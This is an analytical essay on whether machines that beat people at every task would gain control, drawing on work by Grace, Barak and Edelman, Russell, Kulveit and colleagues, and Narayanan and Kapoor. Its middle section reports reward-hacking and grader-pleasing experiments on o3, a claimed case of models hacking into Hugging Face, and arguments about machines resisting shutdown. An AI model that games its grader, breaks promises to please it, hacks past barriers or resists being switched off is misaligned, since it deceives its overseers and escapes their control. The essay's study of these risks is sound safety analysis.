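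Some tasks also require agency. No specification for running a shop can cover every bankrupt supplier and closed road, so a machine that managed one better than the best human manager would need agency. If machines became better than people at *every* task, some of them would therefore have agency, and the gap between steps 2 and 6 would be narrower. But the evidence for this has to come from machines that do such jobs, not from lathes and calculators.

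Grace doubts that selectors want as much agency as they can get. She describes a range of systems that push the world towards some outcome. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off is at one end, and thermostats that also operate the windows are further along. A system at the far end would renovate the house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Only systems near the far end have a reason to seek control of everything, since almost any resource might help them a little.

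Much useful work doesn't require strongly goal-directed machines. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules for what to do in each situation. It reliably tidies the house but doesn't look for strange new ways to do it or try to improve itself. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". She also points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed machines tend to cause expensive surprises, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed ones.

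Since Grace wrote this in 2022, developers have moved further along her range, from the text and image generators she mentioned to agents that attempt whole freelance projects. But Microsoft's draft code, which would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it, is the kind of limit she expected selectors to want. Branwen seems right that performance favours some agency, which is compatible with Grace's point that buyers may want to stop well short of the maximum.

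Grace also argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has AI tools. The agent has some advantages. It can keep the final goal in mind at every stage, it doesn't lose time passing work to and from a tool, and some of its abilities may not be available as tools. The lost time matters a lot for quick, small tasks and very little for big decisions. Being able to multiply in your head helps when comparing grocery prices, but someone buying a house can easily use a calculator.

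### Does strategy reward intelligence less than engineering does?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman developed the same comparison into an argument about planning. They accept that AI will overtake people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They call these fields short-term because people can judge the work itself, such as a program or a bridge design, as soon as it is finished. A software task that takes a person two days is still short-term. Running a company or a country is long-term because nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

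Barak and Edelman ask readers to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. The human executive can ask an adviser to explain how a decision will raise revenue or market share, so the AI executive's advantage would have to come from strategies too complicated for anyone to explain, like a chess program's decision to give up its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. They think such strategies seldom work because the real world is too unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a day next year both can do little better than the seasonal average.

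On this view, AI takes control from people only if systems with long-term goals are much more powerful in several key fields than systems with short-term goals. Otherwise people could use those with short-term goals to defend themselves, for example by proving that important software has no security holes.

Their evidence from human careers is weaker than their point about the weather. They cite data on Swedish men who took intelligence tests for the army, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors about 0.6, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

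But this pattern would also appear if intelligence always helped leaders and many other qualities helped too. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on 16 unrelated qualities, including intelligence. The most successful 0.1% of people would then average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. The data therefore can't show how well an executive would do with far more intelligence than any human has.

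Long-term success also doesn't always depend on long-range prediction. Someone who can't predict what the economy will look like in 2040 can still predict that savings will be useful. An AI with a distant goal could gather money, allies and computing power through a series of short-term successes, and decide later how to use them. Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best in fields that include hacking and technology, which would help it gather these resources. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would win by planning better than everyone else, but it doesn't rule out AI winning through better engineering.

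Barak and Edelman also doubt that training will produce long-term goals by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model receives a score only at the end of a plan with 1,000 steps, and has a 1% chance of ruining the plan at each step, it will reach the end only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it will almost never receive a useful score. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on short tasks, and Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term goal won't consistently emerge from short tasks unless it has some connection with doing well at them.

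They illustrate this with language models that learn to predict the next word. A model could make its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over, since after ten repetitions the next word is almost certain. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, didn't do this. Its training rewarded it for predicting each word a person had written, and never for making later words easier to predict.

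When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. It has since become central to how companies train their best models, so researchers can now look for the aims it produces.

### Does training for performance produce aims?

A machine can exploit a flaw in its scoring without knowing that it is being scored. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on the answer. An AI that played a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a score. A model can also seek reward without hacking, if it decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably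 notice.

The distinction between reliability and agency affects what experiments can prove. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games, although nobody had told them to. This shows that training for a score can produce unintended behaviour, but not that the models had an aim they would carry into new situations, which agency requires.

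Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such an aim. A model whose aim is to please its grader will behave identically to one whose aim is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, therefore made the two aims conflict. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

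The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved at different stages of training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version largely did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when the preferences were reversed. The same tendency grew, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the documents described trivial preferences, such as double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to the documents in general.

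Højmark and colleagues used training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. Their method also doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, which can be incomplete. But they tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

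In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may differ from o3 in many ways, but the result still counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward-seeker.

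The variety of the training may explain part of the difference between models. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a habit helps multiplies its odds by 1.01. If the rounds are split equally among ten kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind helps in 100 rounds, and its odds grow 2.7-fold. The habit of working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000 rounds, and its odds grow about 21,000-fold. If every round used the kind of task the trick works for, the trick would help as often as the general habit.

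*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction concerns the direction in which training pushes a model, and how far a particular model moves also depends on how common the trait was at the start and what else its developers reward.

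If the prediction is right, the purpose-built machines in the LessWrong post are the least likely to develop an aim as a by-product of training, and general-purpose models are the greater worry. A system trained for a single task can score well with a narrow trick, so a general habit of pleasing graders would add little. That habit would help much more in a model trained on thousands of kinds of task.

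### How far does reward-seeking go?

Wanting a high score is very different from wanting to run the world. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that a classic reward-seeker wants a high score in the current episode, meaning the task it is doing. It has no obvious use for power it would gain after the task ends. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This behaviour is closer to obeying the wrong authority than to overcoming opposition.

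A model that seeks approval could become more dangerous in two ways. First, Højmark and colleagues point out that it may seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Such a model would stop behaving well once graders could no longer affect what it cared about, and their experiment can't distinguish it from a model that wants approval for its own sake. Second, even a model that cares only about its score might try to take over the scoring.

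Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and the new framework, thinks something like this has already happened. He says models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had rewarded them for that in training, so in his view they worked out for themselves that it would raise their score. If he is right about the reason, this was agency, because the models chose a new means to an end and got past a barrier people had put there. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the behaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", which doesn't fit an opponent that wins consistently.

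### The missing premise

The argument can get from reliability to agency only by adding a premise about aims. The physicist Aguirre (2025) supplies part of that premise in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the best human level. Systems with only one or two of these properties can be extremely useful and remain tools. A lathe has little of any of them, and a chess program has only narrow intelligence. In his view, the combination would allow machines to replace people wholesale, and governments can stop companies from building it.

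The LessWrong argument would need something like this between steps 5 and 6:

*Selectors will choose general-purpose agents, and some of these agents will pursue aims that people did not intend, even when people try to stop them.*

Some parts of this premise have better support than others. Companies already build and sell general-purpose agents, as Branwen expected. The o3 experiment and, if Meinke is right, the Hugging Face incident support the claim that some agents will pursue unintended aims, but the effect was not reproduced in Olmo 3, which suggests that it depends on how developers train a model. The claim that agents will persist when people try to stop them has the least support here, since an agent pursuing a high score on its current task may have little reason to resist anyone after the task ends.

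The LessWrong writer could accept this premise and still hold that an optimiser gives you what you optimised for. Developers who train a model on a grader's scores are optimising for those scores, so the writer would predict a model that pursues them. But with this premise, the argument no longer needs the claim that a better machine exists for every task, because a single general-purpose agent with the wrong aim could be dangerous even if people were still better than it at half of all tasks. Better machines alone would not create that danger, since even a million lathes would not threaten anyone's control.

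## Does being better at every task give machines control?

Step 6 of the argument, that machines decide what happens, does not follow from better performance alone. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but people choose which calculations to do with it and whether to act on the results.

AI researchers have used calculators to dismiss worries about superhuman AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation" and does not refute it. His reason must be inferred from what he writes about switching machines off. A calculator has no objective that removing its battery could frustrate. A capable general system pursuing a fixed objective would fail at it if switched off, so it would take steps to prevent this, even without any wish to live.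 Russell compares reaching for the switch to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison is less convincing now, because an amateur who knew the right trick could beat a top Go program in roughly that way.

Russell's reason depends on the machine having an objective, and being good at tasks doesn't give it one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason that doesn't depend on an objective. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to work out which sum to do and what the answer meant. AI systems increasingly handle both. A calculator is superhuman at only one task, while step 6 starts from machines that are better at every task. Calculators therefore disprove the claim that being better at one task gives a machine control, but they don't settle whether being better at every task would.

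### From doing a task to holding authority

"Deciding what happens" covers several kinds of involvement, which are easy to see in a bank that lends money for houses.

| The machine's role | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Performing a task | Works out what an applicant can afford to repay | Decide whether to lend |
| Advising on a decision | Recommends lending or refusing | Accept or overrule the recommendation |
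| Making the decision | Approves and refuses loans | Set the lending policy, and take the decisions back if they wish |
| Holding authority | Sets the bank's goals and decides who may lend | Only what the machine allows |

Step 6 holds only in the situation described in the last row. In the situations described in the other rows, people may have handed over a great deal of work, but they keep control because they still choose the goals and can end the arrangement.

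In practice, an adviser can end up making the decisions. A loan officer who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she mostly approves them, even though the decisions are formally hers. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this as the difference between formal and real authority. Someone who has the right to decide but knows less than an adviser will often do what the adviser suggests. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen to politicians, who may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

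Institutions also don't hand over decisions to machines in order of how good the machines are. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes their list of about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as predictions of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations adopt new AI very slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. But the list also suggests that institutions will let a formula influence important decisions long before it is better than everyone at making them. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of the cases.

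### Is control just another task?

A defender of step 6 has a good reply to the calculator example. The loan officer who checks recommendations is performing a task, and so are the manager who sets the lending policy and the directors who supervise the manager. If machines are better at every task, they are better at these too. A bank that keeps people in these jobs will then make slower and worse decisions than a rival that doesn't, and will lose customers.

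The earlier arithmetic about people correcting AI supports this, because a supervisor who improves a fairly accurate system can make a more accurate one worse. For each supervisor, there is therefore a level of system accuracy above which removing her would improve the results. Competition would lead companies to remove people as their systems passed that level, first the loan officer and later her manager. This would not require the machines to have aims of their own.

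Some of this pressure is visible at companies that build AI. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's safety record, complained that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and described Claude's larger role as ordinary business. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can do far more to raise industry standards if it is at the frontier, which gives a cautious company a reason not to fall behind. But he listed sacrifices the company had made, including a delay to one model, so competition hasn't removed every restraint. Leading development tasks is also far short of setting the company's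 goals.

That last difference limits the defender's answer. A task comes with a stated goal, so a machine can be better than a manager at setting a lending policy once the directors have said they want steady profits. But that doesn't settle whether the bank should want steady profits, fast growth or cheap mortgages for nurses. A machine could predict the results of each choice more accurately than any director, which would make it an excellent adviser. It could be better at making the choice only by somebody's standard, and defenders of the argument would have to specify whose. Machines that are better at every task would therefore be better at advising, supervising and making most decisions, but this wouldn't give them the authority to set the goals. People might still give them that authority, for convenience or under pressure, but the machines' superior skill wouldn't oblige people to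 do so.

### Law, ownership and force

The best objection to step 6 is that being a better decision-maker doesn't in itself confer authority, which rests on law, ownership and ultimately force. The people in charge are seldom the best people available. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and a majority shareholder who knows nothing about banking can have a bank's brilliant chief executive dismissed. Similarly, no court would award an AI the bank's shares because it had run the bank superbly for twenty years.

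This serious objection is enough to defeat step 6 as a matter of logic, but how reassuring it is depends on what keeps formal authority in place. From 687, officials called mayors of the palace effectively ruled the Frankish kingdom, in what are now France and western Germany, in the name of kings who did little. The kings kept their title until 751, when the mayor Pepin the Short deposed the last of them after obtaining the pope's view that whoever held the power should be called king. Pepin won the crown because he had the army, the nobles and the Church on his side and nobody who mattered would still act on the king's orders, not because he was a better administrator.

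Shareholders, voters and governments are in a stronger position than the last Frankish kings because many people act on their orders. Clerks record who owns what, judges rule on disputes, and police officers and soldiers enforce the rulings. But these are jobs too, and machines that are better at every task would be better at them. If machines did all of this work, a shareholder's authority would depend on the machines continuing to obey. They might do so indefinitely, but the authority that the objection relies on would no longer be independent of them. Everyone below the people giving orders would also lose the protection of those orders needing other people to carry them out.

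### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work and thought. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI replaces that work, the dependence ends and the deliberate steering weakens too.

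People's control over the economy depends on their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the country's output goes to pay for labour. People earn money mainly by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI did the work, most of the money would by default stop going to workers. Strikes would lose their force because companies could replace the strikers with software, and boycotts would too because people would have little to spend.

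Kulveit and colleagues expect several incentives to shift work and oversight from people to machines. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that don't. Training a surgeon takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI by paying for more computing. Employers face taxes and regulations when they hire people, but few when they use AI. People may also stop training for a profession they expect machines to take over, leaving fewer who could do the work if anyone wanted humans to do it again.

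People could lose control of the economy without getting poorer. Suppose people direct all 100 units of an economy's spending, and then the economy grows twentyfold while the amount they direct only doubles. They are twice as rich on average, but they direct only 200 of the 2,000 units, or 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that healthy growth figures could hide it. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Owning capital may not prevent either kind. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That example fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute, since aristocrats who lost influence could generally still afford food.

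Their account of culture treats ideas as spreading from host to host. Those hosts have always been human, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems could invent, spread and act on ideas, this limit would weaken, and a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating. The case shows machines helping to transmit culture that still depended on human interest.

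Kulveit and colleagues make a more worrying argument about the state. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight, and they trace many of the benefits citizens receive to these needs. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to consider whether troops will obey an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police, automated offices and tax revenue from AI companies would have fewer reasons to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

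As evidence, they point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took the profits from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the state directly, as it would if governments lived on taxes from AI. Norway, a hopeful exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions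 can survive a government's new source of income.

Spending on pensioners also weakens the claim that states look after people because they need their work. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet governments in many democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on the rest of the population. No government has yet been able to do without everyone's labour, so it is untested whether voters would keep their influence if one could.

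Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens who lived on those payments would lose their economic leverage over the government, and the government would gain leverage over them. Businesses that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws may bring them more money.

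The AI systems in this account could all follow their instructions perfectly, so it describes a more plausible way to lose control than anything in the LessWrong post's five sentences about tasks. But its conclusion differs slightly from step 6, in which *machines* decide. Here people could lose control without machines gaining it, because a few owners and officials might decide for everybody else, or competition might drive events in a direction that nobody chose, as it did with the two electricity traders.

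The mechanism is clear, but how strong it would be and how fast it would work are guesswork. Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from history and incentives. They suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, but admit that many institutions have no outside standard for judging how well they serve people. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result, but nobody has the data to derive such a figure. Showing that people will lose influence also isn't enough to show that the loss could end in extinction, since a government that ignores its citizens may still have no reason to take their food.

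### The rising cost of taking decisions back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, briefly describes how control could erode. In its scenario, companies first let AI write emails, then run projects, then manage departments and supply chains. As AI speeds up business, companies need more AI to keep pace. People lose the skills they would need to step back in, and essential services come to depend on systems that no one can remove without enormous disruption. The paper compares these systems to a power grid, which a country is free to shut down but never will.

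People can keep formal control over a machine but lose the benefit of it, because turning the machine off becomes too expensive. Suppose a company's directors think their AI has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If replacing it costs $5 million, they should replace it. If years of dependence have raised the cost to $50 million, they will keep it, even though it is just as dangerous as before and they have every legal right to turn it off. In Russell's account, the machine prevents people from using its off switch, whereas here only the cost of replacing the machine deters them. This dependence is close to the servitude that Samuel Butler warned of in 1863.

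However, people can depend on a technology and still control it. Countries can't switch off their power grids, but they can decide who runs them, what electricity costs and which power stations to close. Similarly, a society that couldn't live without AI might still be able to replace one system with another. It would lose that ability if every available system had the same fault, or if nobody could tell whether a replacement was better.

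Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces will find it hardest to resist relying on AI. Removing AI from the military would endanger a country, so its government would have to rely on automated defences whether or not it trusted them. They describe control passing to machines without a coup, through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money.

### Can people stop capability from becoming power?

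Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, perhaps without limit, but deny that this must give it control. They replace the word "intelligence" with "capability", meaning what a system can do, and "power", meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have grown far more powerful since prehistory with almost no change to their biology, because they built better tools. On this view AI is one more tool, and the relevant comparison is between an AI and people who use AI.

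Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared sequence into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on blocking the first step and concentrate on giving a powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on blocking the first step instead. They argue that an AI gets access to money, machinery and important decisions only if somebody grants it, so people can limit its power however capable it becomes.

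Before the industrial revolution, most jobs were manual labour. Factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring machines, programming them and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar change with AI, in which a growing share of human work will consist of directing and checking it. This includes specifying exactly what people want from AI, which is hard, as it is when commissioning software. They expect markets to drive this change because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they expect regulation to help where markets fail.

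Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes. They also note that companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and aviation competed by cutting corners until regulation made them bear the costs. With so few car companies, it is hard to separate the effect of safety from that of other differences between them, but the history of the older industries shows that governments can change what competition rewards. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that firms with strict oversight will lose is too simple for industries like these.

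Road accidents are easy to see and to blame on a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media was different. Its recommendation systems may have done widespread harm, but it is very difficult to trace a particular harm to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would resemble the social media case, because no single decision to automate an office would produce a victim who could sue.

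Their reliance on markets has a weakness that follows from step 2. Suppose an AI's mistakes cost a company $1,000 each, and a checker paid $50,000 a year catches half of them. If the AI makes 1,000 mistakes a year, the checker saves the company $500,000. If a better model makes only ten, she saves $5,000, and the company has no commercial reason to keep her. The commercial case for human checking therefore weakens as machines improve. It also leaves out whatever else she contributed, such as knowing how to do the job if the system had to be removed. Regulation could require companies to keep her, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and that countries without the rule may gain an advantage.

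Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should approve everything an AI does. Like their critics, they expect that arrangement to turn the human into a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. The two sides disagree about whether people can keep control with lighter oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, partly because a system has to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. That test would catch a system that is clumsy or takes orders too literally, but it is less likely to catch one that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, as the late version of OpenAI's o3 did.

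They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it excludes the case where Hendrycks and colleagues think competition is fiercest and where a regulator can do least. The omission also matters for the objection from law, ownership and force, because law and ownership ultimately depend on force.

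The two sides are closer on slower dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy among the risks of AI, and they think these deserve more attention than a machine takeover, but they doubt that such harms would end humanity. They draw a parallel with the industrial revolution, which brought terrible working conditions and also provoked the rise of socialism. But nineteenth-century workers could stop the factories by walking out. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people in a fully automated economy would have the same grievances but couldn't stop production by striking.

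Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a world that falls short of the one in step 6. Their essay covers AI far more advanced than today's, but they reject the idea of an AI that far outperforms people who use AI, and they say they don't know what will follow the period they describe. In late 2025 they published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, and that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore gives more reason to expect people to stay in control of AI they can still usefully direct than of machines that are better at everything, including directing.

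### What is keeping the risk low now?

If people were already preventing capable machines from gaining power, a leading AI company would be a good place to see it. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

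Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or to its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

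The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the review doesn't test the defences they care about most, which lie outside AI companies, such as secure infrastructure and the rules that govern banks or hospitals. The review also concerns sudden catastrophe, so it offers no evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. Still, METR relies on a limit on capability that Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics all expect to disappear.

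There are signs that this limit is weakening. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. It still rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as low, but less confidently, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR, which had much fuller access to Anthropic's data, reviewed that part of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

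It is safe to rely on models' limited capability only while someone can tell how capable they are. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.
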